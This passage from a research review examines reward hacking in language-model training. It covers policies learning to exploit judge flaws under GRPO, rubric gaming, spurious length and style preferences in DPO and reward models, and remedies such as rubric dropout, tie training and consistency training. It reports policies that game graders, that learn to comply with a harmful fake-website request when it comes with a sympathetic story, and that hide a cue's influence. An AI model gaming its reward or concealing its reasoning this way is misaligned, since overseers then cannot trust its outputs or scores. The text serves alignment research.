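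Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would start. When exposure was twice as high, exploitation started in about half the time, which is consistent with the policy needing a more or less fixed number of rewarded examples. In these runs, it had collected between 234 and 804 of them by the time exploitation started. The policy did not learn to exploit any trick with a starting exposure below 1.92 in the main runs.

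The team then recorded predictions for ten more runs before starting them. In six, they seeded only two tricks, at 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different tricks. Exposure predicted the right trick in all six. In the other four, they blocked one trick with a fixed rule, as a developer might after discovering a flaw, and exposure was right in three. When they blocked the trick that had prevailed in the original run, the policy found another, and exploitation was delayed by only 10 or 20 steps.

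Exposure describes the starting policy, so it does not predict what the model learns after the first trick. In six runs the model later learned a second trick, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most responses in a group use the same trick, the group's average reward approaches that trick's acceptance rate, so only a trick with a higher rate can still earn a positive advantage.

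The study's main weakness is the seeding. In the main runs, tricks replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and the three runs without seeding had no exploitation. The results are therefore good evidence about the order in which a policy picks up tricks it already produces, but much weaker evidence about how often an ordinary policy produces such tricks. They also come from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, one kind of mathematics problem and a list of tricks known in advance. A larger model trained for longer might find tricks not on the list.

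### Why exploitation appeared only on hard prompts

The policy exploited a trick in 12 runs, all of them on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, the policy did not exploit even tricks with exposures as high as 9.4. In seven of the twelve pairs of runs that differed only in problem set, the policy exploited a trick on the hard problems but not on the easy ones.

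The explanation lies in how GRPO turns rewards into advantages. Suppose the judge gives 1 to the responses it accepts and 0 to the rest, and accepts a share *q* of a group of eight. The mean reward is *q*, so an accepted response lies 1 − *q* above it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The 7/8 appears because the training software divides by seven, and not eight, when it computes the variance.

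| Accepted responses out of 8 | Advantage of an accepted response | Advantage of a rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |

A trick that fools the judge gets an advantage of about 2.5 when nothing else in the group succeeds, but only 0.54 when there are five honest successes. In the first ten steps of the actual runs, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19% to 23% of responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted trick therefore got about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems.

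A trick that the judge accepts only some of the time faces a further obstacle on easy problems, because it has to beat the average response. If the judge accepts it at rate FPR, its expected advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

With a false-positive rate of 61%, this is about +0.98 on hard problems, where *q* is 21%, and about −0.08 on easy problems, where *q* is 65%. Training therefore strengthens the trick on hard problems and slightly discourages it on easy ones. When Lyu and colleagues weighted this quantity by how often the policy produced each trick, it separated exploited from unexploited tricks even better than exposure did, at 99.3%.

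The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so they differed in more than difficulty. The gap in acceptance rates remained within a single collection, but the team did not train on one collection alone.

If difficulty is the cause, shortcuts should form where honest success is rare, and the same judge flaw can then have opposite effects on two variants of a task. Suppose a judge accepts an apology followed by the finished fake website half the time, however the user words the request. When the user asks plainly for the site, the policy already refuses properly in most attempts, and the judge accepts 75% of its responses. Apologising and complying then scores −0.58 on the formula above, so training discourages it. When the request includes the story about the factory and the corrupt officials, suppose the judge accepts only 12.5% of responses. The same behaviour then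 scores +1.13, so training encourages it. The policy learns a prompt-specific shortcut, apologising and complying when the request includes the story and refusing otherwise, even though the judge is equally lenient on both requests. This is an inference from the mathematics, as Lyu and colleagues did not train on different versions of the same task.

### Adding known biases to a judge

On open-ended tasks, it is hard to tell whether a rising score means better responses. Wang and colleagues got round this in a training environment called CHERRL by adding biases they had chosen themselves. One judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scores each response against its rubric. A second copy only checks for a particular feature, and the policy receives

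$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\,b$$

where *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. The first judge's score stands in for true quality. It presumably has biases of its own, but the gap between the two scores comes only from the added one.

The team used four features: certain words, a tone of kind wishes, a passage of self-praise, and a fixed three-part layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature separately on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and on HealthBench. In six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset, the model learned to exploit the bias. The table lists the step at which both the gap in scores and the use of the feature among top-scoring responses became clear. The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, compares how common the feature was in good responses and in the rest. A value of 1 means no connection,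 and a value below 1 means the feature tended to appear in worse responses.

| Collection | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

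Within each collection, models started exploiting a feature earlier when it more often accompanied good responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces such a feature along with the good answer, so it is already common when the bonus begins to matter. This is consistent with Egashira and colleagues, who found that rare phrases survive only if they accompany right answers. However, each collection has only three data points, and none of the odds ratios is far above 1, so the data mainly show that models take longer to start exploiting features found in worse answers.

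The two combinations without exploitation are kind wishes on VerInstruct and the three-part layout on HealthBench. The policy did learn each of these biases on the other collection, so whether it learned them depended on the kind of prompt. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced the feature too rarely on those prompts, which would mean the feature's exposure was close to zero, and that longer training might have changed the result.

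After a policy discovers a bias, it can still take time to exploit it fully. In most runs the feature spread rapidly after onset, but the layout spread slowly regardless of the bonus's size. When asked directly to use each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%, so the layout may have spread slowly because it was hard for the policy to produce.

Learning to earn the bonus reduced the policies' real performance. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without an added bonus raised this to 47.4. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1, worse than no training. The bonuses for certain words and for tone gave 44.4 and 43.2, which removed most of the benefit of training. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares pairs of responses, some of the affected models lost almost nothing. The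 team suspects that the judge model was biased toward the same features.

### Ordinary judges and incomplete rubrics

Two other 2026 studies looked for the same divergence with judges nobody had tampered with. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. The training judge was either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then regraded the responses against the same rubrics, and its grades did not influence training.

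Every 25 steps, the team listed the rubric criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit and measured the share of that credit that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% without climbing. On HealthBench, which the team had not used in training, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, was still improving at the end.

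The judges wrongly credited responses that met only one part of a two-part criterion, only implied a required claim, or made a related point instead of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policies were increasingly producing the kind of response that both judges already misgraded, rather than finding new ways to exploit them.

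A better judge does not help if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. The trained policy's responses were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on claims being true or on leaving something out. In the decomposition, *B* includes everything the rubric omits, even when the judge applies the rubric perfectly.

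In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with rewards from GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much, grade the model on a hard portion of HealthBench. Both scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On scientific questions, Sonnet's score fell more than 21 points from its peak by step 600. Greater strictness would make Sonnet's scores lower throughout, but it would not explain why they fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose. Sonnet's own errors might have changed as the responses did, but a real decline in quality is more likely, because the responses late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

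Their remedy, which they call rubric dropout, removes a random part of the rubric at each training step. The same reduced rubric applies to all responses to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable. A response that relies on one easily gamed criterion then earns its reward only some of the time.

Removing about half the criteria raised Sonnet's average score for the 8-billion-parameter model over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on scientific ones. The largest medical gain was three points, for a 4-billion-parameter model. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained nothing on medical questions at this setting, and the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with 60% of the criteria removed than with none removed. Rubrics often state the same requirement in several ways, so a trick can still earn reward if a duplicate criterion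 remains. Removing similar criteria together added another 0.8 to 2.8 points. Nearly all of these figures come from single runs.

Dropout slowed the decline without preventing it. Peak scores hardly changed, and on scientific questions the 8-billion-parameter model still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The decline may persist because a response that the full rubric overrates still scores above its group on average. If training keeps each criterion with probability 1 − *f*, a response's expected lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is 1 − *f* times its lead under the full rubric. Dropout also adds noise, especially to responses whose lead depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise may be why dropout helps. If so, dropout makes a bias harder to learn but doesn't remove it from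 the reward.

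## Shortcuts in preference data and in learned reward models

In reinforcement learning, a policy must use a shortcut before the grader can reward it, but training on fixed preference pairs can teach a shortcut the policy has never used. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response even if the policy would never have written it. A feature unrelated to quality can therefore enter the model just because it is more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones. A reward model trained on the same pairs can learn the same feature and pass it on to every policy it grades.

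### When longer responses win 70% of the time

Suppose the preferred response is the longer one in 70% of pairs, and imagine a model that notices nothing about the responses except which is longer. Let *w* be the lead in implicit reward that the model gives the longer response. Each pair pushes *w* towards the recorded choice, with a strength equal to the probability the model currently gives to the opposite choice. When *w* is zero, all pairs push equally hard, so the 70% outweigh the 30% and *w* rises. As it rises, pairs won by the longer response push less and the others push more, until the two sides balance:

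$$0.7\,(1-\sigma(w)) = 0.3\,\sigma(w), \qquad w = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

Training on a million such pairs instead of a thousand would bring *w* closer to 0.85, not to zero. The effect on the policy can be large, because the implicit reward is β times the change in a response's log-probability. With β = 0.1, a reward lead of 0.85 multiplies the odds of a long response over a short one by about 4,800. A moderate preference for length in the data can therefore make a model produce long responses almost every time, at least if it has nothing else to learn from.

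Now suppose the model can also detect which response is better. The better response is longer in 500 of 600 pairs and shorter in the other 100. Annotators ignore length and pick the better response 80% of the time, so they choose the longer response in 400 of the first 500 pairs and in 20 of the other 100, which is again 70% overall. But once quality is accounted for, length does not help predict which response annotators choose, so the right weight on length is zero. A model would learn that weight if it detected quality perfectly, and 0.85 if it could not detect quality at all. Real models probably fall somewhere between, since length is much easier to detect than quality.

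### Two sources of reliance

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse this problem for DPO in general. They describe each response by a list of features, some of which determine its quality while the rest are irrelevant, and treat the implicit reward as a weighted sum of them. They also assume that the reward differences stay small, which makes the S-shaped function in the DPO loss nearly a straight line and gives an explicit formula for the weights that training reaches. With one quality feature and one irrelevant feature, each scaled so that its average squared difference within a pair is 1, the weight on the irrelevant feature is

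$$w_s \approx \frac{2\,(\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c)}{1-\rho^2}$$

Here μ_s is the average amount by which the preferred response exceeds the rejected one in the irrelevant feature, and μ_c is the same average for quality. The average product of the two differences, ρ, measures how strongly they are associated.

The first source of reliance is the average tilt, μ_s. If a pair counts as +1 when the preferred response is longer and −1 when it is shorter, the 70% example has a tilt of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With no correlation between length and quality, the formula gives a weight of 0.8, close to the exact value of 0.85.

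The second source is the correlation, ρ, which can produce a weight even when the tilt is zero. Suppose the better response wins 80% of the time, so that μ_c is 0.6, and ρ is 0.3. If longer responses win exactly half the time, *w*_s is about −0.4. Better responses tend to be longer in this data, so longer responses would win more than half the time if length had no effect. They win only half, so the model learns to penalise length.

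The two sources can also cancel. In the 600 pairs above, μ_s is 0.4, μ_c is 0.6 and ρ is two-thirds, so the weight is zero. Under the paper's theorem, a tilt or a correlation "generically" leads to reliance, which allows exact cancellation as an exception. This exception arises whenever annotators choose by quality alone, as Bradley-Terry describes, and the model can represent everything they mean by quality. The theorem matters in practice when an irrelevant feature helps to predict the annotators' choices beyond what the model's representation of quality predicts.

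A weight on an irrelevant feature does harm when the feature stops accompanying good responses after training, and more training data with the old correlation does not prevent that harm. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post by the same team, reports a test in which the researchers reversed the correlation after training a small neural network. The network chose correctly only about 25% of the time, whether it had trained on 2,000 or 128,000 pairs. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) makes a broader causal argument about the limits of observational data and recommends collecting preference data through targeted interventions.

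Other methods that learn from fixed examples have the same weakness. A 2025 workshop paper compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning and KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. The researchers added spurious features to the training tasks and set the degree of correlation at 10% or 90%. The stronger correlation often, but not always, hurt the models' performance. No method was the most robust on every task. DPO and KTO held up relatively well in mathematical reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that depended heavily on context.

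### Training on ties

As a remedy, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in irrelevant features. For each tie, a coin flip decides which response to label as preferred. The DPO loss stays the same.

Labelling ties at random weakens a model's existing preference for longer responses. Suppose the model already gives longer responses a lead of 0.85. If the coin toss picks the longer response, which the model already favoured, the pair pushes *w* up with a strength of 0.3. If it picks the shorter one, the pair pushes *w* down with a strength of 0.7. The average push is 0.2 downward, and it stops only when *w* reaches zero. In the 70% example, adding 100 ties to 100 ordinary pairs means that the longer response wins 120 times out of 200, and *w* falls from 0.85 to 0.41.

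Ties weaken both sources of reliance. If there are *t* ties for each ordinary pair, and the irrelevant feature differs as much in the ties as in the ordinary pairs, the formula becomes

$$w_s \approx \frac{2\,(\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c)}{1-\rho^2+t}$$

The tilt and the correlation with quality both appear in the numerator. Ties add only to the denominator, so they shrink the shortcut's weight whether it came from the tilt or from the correlation. They do not directly affect the weight for quality, because the two responses in a tie are equal in quality.

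To test ties on a language model, the team had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct recommend one of two invented hotels. Features such as price, distance from a convention centre and star rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size and number of employees had no effect on which was better, but in training they had a 0.99 correlation with the hotel's true value. The team then tested the model on hotels with the same correlation, with none, and with the correlation reversed. The percentages show how often the model recommended the better hotel.

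| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained with ties had more training data in total, which might explain part of their advantage. But the two kinds of tie came in equal numbers, so the ten-point gap between them under the reversed correlation must come from the contrast within the ties. Under the simple theory, a model that still relies somewhat on the irrelevant features should do worse when their correlation is reversed than when it is absent, yet the model in the last row did better. The two tests may differ in difficulty, or the ties may have changed more than the weights the theory describes.

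Developers could obtain ties by letting annotators mark two responses as equally good. According to the team's post, some companies seem to do this already but then discard the tied pairs. Developers could also ask a model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, then have annotators check the result. If the ties are varied enough, developers don't need to know which irrelevant features they are correcting. Correcting a named feature by always preferring the response with less of it can make the model averse to that feature. Ties don't have this effect, because they stop changing the model's preference for a feature once that preference reaches zero.

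However, someone has to judge that two responses are equally good. If annotators overrate length, then when a long response and a short one look equally good to them, the long one is worse. Training on that pair teaches the model to overrate length as much as the annotators do. A reader raised this problem in the comments under the post, distinguishing how good a response looks at a glance from how good it looks after careful checking. One of the researchers agreed that ties chosen by careful checking can make a model rely less on the first impression but cannot take it beyond what careful checking reveals.

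### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties change a model much more than others. If the model already gives both responses in a tie the same implicit reward, training on the pair has no effect. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, derive how much a single tie should reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant features. The reduction depends on two factors:

- how large a gap in implicit reward the model gives the two responses;
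- whether closing that gap moves the weights in a useful direction once training has readjusted the other weights.

The second factor can make a tie counterproductive, because closing the gap may increase the model's overall reliance on irrelevant features. In a simulation with simple weighted features, the formula was right 99.8% of the time about whether a tie would help or hurt.

Calculating the second factor for a language model takes a lot of compute. The gap only requires running the trained model and its reference model on both responses. The team proves that, under certain statistical assumptions, ranking ties by gap size is the best strategy that uses only the gaps. The procedure has four steps.

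1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs.
2. Make candidate ties by changing the irrelevant features of preferred responses.
3. Keep the ties with the largest gaps in implicit reward.
4. Train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

The team tested the procedure on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a version of the hotel task and a second task about emojis. In the emoji task, the safe response was always preferred. The researchers inserted emojis into both responses, usually giving the safe one more in training and fewer in the test. They made ties by deleting the emojis from safe responses. With 500 ties, selection by gap gave 92.1% accuracy on hotels when the correlation was reversed, compared with 74.6% for ties chosen at random. On emojis, accuracy was 68.4% with selection by gap and 59.3% with random ties. Selecting 300 ties by gap on hotels,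 or 500 on emojis, was enough to beat 750 random ones. The more resource-intensive method that estimates both factors did about as well on hotels and worse on emojis.

The advantage narrows as the selected set approaches the whole pool, so selection mainly reduces the number of ties to train on, but it requires first training a model to rank them. The experiments also depend on knowing which features are irrelevant, because the researchers built the ties by changing exactly those features. The experiments don't establish how well the ranking works on ties from ordinary preference data, where small differences in quality could also produce large gaps.

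### Penalising known shortcuts in a reward model

Developers who train a separate reward model can also address shortcuts in that model. In PRISM (Ye and colleagues), simple programs measure features such as each response's length and vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates others, such as sycophancy, from 0 to 10. PRISM then adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss.

The first term compares the measured features of the two responses in a pair. The more similar they are, the larger the reward margin the loss requires for the preferred response. This gives slightly more weight to pairs that the model cannot rank by length or tone. With the settings used, the margin rises by at most 0.1 points, which increases the gradient from a pair with equal rewards by about 5%. The second term penalises any correlation between the reward and each measured feature across a batch of responses.

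On RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, PRISM scored 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for a standard reward model of the same size from the project that supplied the training data. RM-Bench is a harder test of reliance on style because the better answer has the more elaborate style in its Easy part, while the worse answer does in its Hard part. PRISM's average of 71.0% was the highest of the 13 models compared, but it scored 90.6% on the Easy part and only 46.9% on the Hard part, where it scored the worse answer higher more than half the time.

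This appears to conflict with another of the paper's results, that the reward's correlations with length, tone and sycophancy on RM-Bench were close to zero. But style can still decide individual comparisons when the correlation across many responses is near zero. "Style" also includes formatting, which is not among the features that the paper describes measuring. The measured features include helpfulness, which a reward model ought to reward. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on knowing the shortcuts in advance. They also trained policies with the resulting reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, a general test of responses, these policies won more comparisons than policies trained with a standard reward model, and their answers were not unusually long.

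### Editing the preferred response

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) looks for shortcuts by editing the preferred response during training. Fixed rules change its surface, for example by removing headings, repeated summaries or overconfident phrases, while the prompt and the rejected response stay the same. For mathematics and code, stricter rules protect numbers, equations and program logic. If the reward model's preference depends on quality, these edits should barely affect it.

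For each pair, the method measures how far the edits move the preferred response's lead over the rejected one. It adds a penalty if an edit makes the rejected response score higher. The result is a sensitivity score *s*, and the pair's weight in the loss becomes

$$\text{weight} = \max(0.1,\ 1-s)$$

Suppose a preferred response leads by 1.2 points, but only by 0.5 after an edit removes its headings. The sensitivity is 0.7, and the pair counts for 30% of its normal weight. Because the model changes during training, the method keeps recomputing these scores, which adds about 12% to the training compute.

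The team trained reward models from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the same preference data, with and without DynaCF. The RM-Bench results are below, with PRISM and another published reward model for comparison. Those two have different training data and base models, so only the comparisons within each Qwen model isolate the effect of DynaCF.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard training | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
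| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard training | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% |
| PRISM (Llama-3.1-8B) | 90.6% | 46.9% | 71.0% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 53.0% | 70.0% |

Most of the improvement is on the Hard part, where style is misleading, as expected if the method reduces reliance on style. Almost all the rest is on the medium-difficulty Normal part, where the smaller model rose from 74.4% to 78.2% and the larger one from 76.6% to 78.0%. But even the best score on the Hard part is only slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing. On RewardBench 2, the larger model improved only from 67.9% to 68.0%.

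When the sensitivity scores were computed only once, before training, the 4-billion-parameter model's average fell to 66.4%, below the result of standard training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned its shortcuts, so its reactions to edits do little to predict which pairs will cause problems later. Adding the edited responses to the training data as further preferred examples also lowered performance slightly.

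DynaCF reduces the influence of suspicious pairs but does not train the model toward a different judgment. Training on a tie between the original response and its edited version would teach the model to give both the same reward. That would be riskier if the edit had damaged the response, and DynaCF's check for damage is loose. In ordinary conversation, an edited response passes if it keeps at least 55% of the original's tokens, which does not guarantee that it keeps the meaning. The method also edits only preferred responses, so it can miss shortcuts in rejected ones.

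### Changing the response and changing the prompt

These methods can expose a bias that a grader shows on every prompt, because they compare different responses to the same prompt. Suppose a grader always gives extra points for length. If an editor pads responses without changing their quality, any consistent rise in the grader's scores measures the bias. Comparing prompt variants would miss it, because a policy that pads every response is already consistent across variants and would incur no penalty.

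The division is not strict. In the comments under the post on tie training, a reader noted that consistency training can vary features of the response as well as the prompt, and one of the researchers agreed. The comparison needs to change the feature that earns the undeserved reward, whether that feature is in the prompt or the response.

For some shortcuts, that feature depends on the prompt. Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer to a question and the policy agrees. An editor can remove flattery from the response without changing the answer, but removing the agreement would turn a wrong answer into a right one. The two responses would then differ in quality and could not serve as a tie. Deleting the user's guess from the prompt avoids this problem because the correct answer stays the same.

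## The argument that consistency across prompts removes shortcuts

A developer can detect sycophancy without knowing the correct answer by asking a question with and without the user's guess and comparing the responses. Consistency training penalises the difference between them. The reasoning is that a shortcut makes responses change with the prompt variant, while the intended behaviour keeps them the same, so a policy whose responses stop changing should have dropped the shortcut. This conclusion rests on five premises, each of which can be false.

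### The general objective

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a formula that covers many methods. For two variants *x*₁ and *x*₂ of a task *z*, it amounts to

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,x_1,\,x_2}\Big[d\big(f(x_1),\, f(x_2)\big)\Big]$$

Here *f* is a function of the model's outputs or internal state on a prompt, *d* measures the distance between two values of *f*, and 𝔼 is the average over tasks and pairs of variants. Developers can train on this loss alone or add it, weighted by λ, to the ordinary training objective. A larger λ trades more reward for consistency.

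Suppose *f* is the probability that the model builds the fake website, which is 5% for the plain request and 40% when the user adds the story about the factory. If *d* is the squared difference, the loss is 0.35², or about 0.12. The loss is zero whenever the two probabilities are equal, whether both are 5%, 40% or 100%. Some methods therefore fix the behaviour on one variant as a reference and change only the behaviour on the other.

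### What to hold constant

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta et al., 2026) compares three choices of *f*. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), *f* is the response. The original model answers the clean prompt, and supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of that response after the wrapped prompt. In activation consistency training (ACT), *f* is the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Training minimises the squared distance between the activations on the wrapped prompt and the original model's activations on the clean prompt, at the final tokens the two prompts share.

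Both methods can also discourage the model from mentioning the cue, because the clean prompt has no cue for a response to mention. Imran and colleagues found that BCT made two models less likely to mention a cue on questions where they still followed it, which makes the cue's influence harder to notice.

Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) holds constant only how often one chosen behaviour occurs and lets the rest of the wording vary. If a model picks the user's suggested option in 40% of attempts with the suggestion and 5% without it, reinforcement learning rewards responses that bring the 40% down towards 5%. The rates have to match on each question, because a model that switches towards the suggestion on half its questions and away from it on the other half could have the same overall rate in both cases, even though every answer changed.

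A much looser choice of *f* is the average reward. Suppose the model meets the plain request with a one-line refusal every time, and the judge awards each refusal 1.25. When the user adds the story, the model gives a constructive refusal worth 2.50 in nine attempts out of 14, and builds the website, for −1.00, in the other five. The average is

$$\frac{9 \times 2.50 - 5 \times 1.00}{14} = 1.25$$

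The two averages are equal, so the penalty is zero, even though the model builds the site in 36% of attempts on one variant and never on the other. The penalty can also be positive when the model behaves the same way on both variants. If the right letter in a multiple-choice variant earns 1 and a one-line refusal in free text earns 1.25, a model that always declines in both formats has a gap of 0.25, and the penalty pushes it to change.

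### Why score variants together

GRPO and most other training methods score one prompt at a time. In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this practice underlies failures as different as sycophancy and contradictory factual claims. If a model agrees with one user and then with another who holds the opposite view, each response may look reasonable when scored on its own.

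The proposed consistency function φ scores the responses to a group of related prompts together. In the simplest version, φ is −1 if the prompts are related in a specified way but the responses lack the relation this requires, and 0 otherwise. For sycophancy, the prompts ask the same thing and differ only in the preference the user reveals, so the responses must have the same meaning. Other rules require the responses to differ. If two statements contradict each other, for example, the model should not call both true.

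A small example shows why separate scores cannot express such a rule. A user asks which of two equally good essays, A and B, is better. In one prompt the user claims to have written A, and in the other to have written B. Either verdict is acceptable, but it should not depend on the author. The verdicts (A, A) and (B, B) should therefore both outscore (A, B) and (B, A). If *r*₁ and *r*₂ score the two prompts separately, then

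$$[r_1(A) + r_2(A)] + [r_1(B) + r_2(B)] = [r_1(A) + r_2(B)] + [r_1(B) + r_2(A)]$$

The consistent pairs on the left have the same total as the inconsistent pairs on the right, so they cannot both score higher.

This argument matters when the developer does not know which answer is right, or accepts several. If the right answer is known, rewarding it whether or not the prompt includes the user's guess is enough. Pres and colleagues also accept that consistency may emerge from ordinary training on enough varied data, but they argue that developers are running out of new text to train on and that the failures persist.

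A rule that compares single responses also penalises randomness. If a model chooses essay A half the time on both prompts, two sampled verdicts will differ half the time and φ will average −0.5. Comparing how often the model chooses A on each prompt would give a difference of zero. Requiring exact agreement is therefore stricter than requiring that the model have no shortcut.

Someone still has to specify which prompts are related and how their responses should match. Pres and colleagues consider this easier than specifying the right response. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies consistency as a possible training signal for philosophy, similarly argues that people who disagree about whether insects are conscious can still agree that a model should give the same average answer to two wordings of the question. In his preliminary experiment, however, consistency was only weakly related to competence.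 Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and error in rating critiques on conceptual topics was 0.38, and including an outlier he had removed lowered it to 0.19.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Consistency training has also been used to make up for a shortage of labelled data. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, trained classifiers with a supervised loss on a few labelled examples and a consistency loss on many unlabelled ones. The consistency loss penalised the model for classifying an altered example differently from the original. To alter a film review, for instance, they translated it into French and back. With only 20 labelled reviews, their model had an error rate of 4.2%, lower than that of the previous best model, which had trained on 25,000.

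Their explanation links two examples if an alteration can turn one into the other. As long as alterations never change the correct label, one labelled example settles the label of everything linked to it, directly or through other examples. With *k* equally likely clusters of linked examples and *m* labelled examples drawn at random, the chance that a new example falls in a cluster without a label is

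$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^m$$

If 20 labelled examples are drawn at random from equally sized clusters, the chance that a given cluster gets none is about one in a million with two clusters and 82% with 100. The consistency loss only spreads labels within a cluster, so the labelled examples have to be correct, because a wrong label would spread in the same way.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method, invariant risk minimisation, that uses differences between datasets to find shortcuts. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise cows by green pasture, because most photographs of cows show them on grass. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies, while the link between cows and their shape does not. The method looks for features on which the same final classifier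 is best in every environment (here, every country).

Arjovsky and colleagues also give a numerical example in which *X*₁ influences *Y*, *Y* influences *X*₂, and the amount of noise differs between two environments. The best prediction of *Y* from *X*₁ alone is *Y* = *X*₁ in both environments. When the prediction also uses *X*₂, the best weight on *X*₂ is 10/11 in one environment and 20/21 in the other, so the method rejects *X*₂ even though it improves the predictions in both. But if the link between grass and cows were equally strong in every country, the method would not reject grass.

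The original guarantee that such a predictor works in new environments covers only linear models and requires varied training environments, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a linear model in which the link to the label varies between environments for *d* of the features. The method finds the right predictor if there are more than *d* environments, and otherwise relies on some of those *d* features. For complex data such as images, *d* will usually be far larger than the number of environments.

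For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised loss and behaves almost exactly like the right predictor in the training environments. In environments that differ enough from these, it behaves like a predictor trained without the penalty. If the unwanted correlations reverse, its accuracy drops almost to zero. The results also apply to related methods that penalise differences in average loss.

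Prompt variants offer something that the photographs do not, which is the same task in two versions. Imagine a policy whose score for a response is a weighted sum of features, and a pair of prompts that differ only in irrelevant ones. If **u**₁ and **u**₂ list the irrelevant features of the two prompts and **w** lists the policy's weights on them, equal scores require

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{u}_1 - \mathbf{u}_2) = 0$$

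In a linear model, each pair of prompt variants rules out reliance along one direction, so removing all reliance on *d* irrelevant features takes at least *d* pairs that differ in independent ways. Language models also need varied pairs, but because they are not linear, even *d* such pairs would not guarantee that all the reliance is removed.

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, applied invariance to preference training by requiring equal expected reward across groups of data. The data had no group labels, so they added a classifier that splits the model's responses into the two groups with the largest difference in reward. They then trained the policy to maximise its reward minus a penalty on the variance between the groups. They also relaxed the KL penalty for the harder group to allow more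 exploration.

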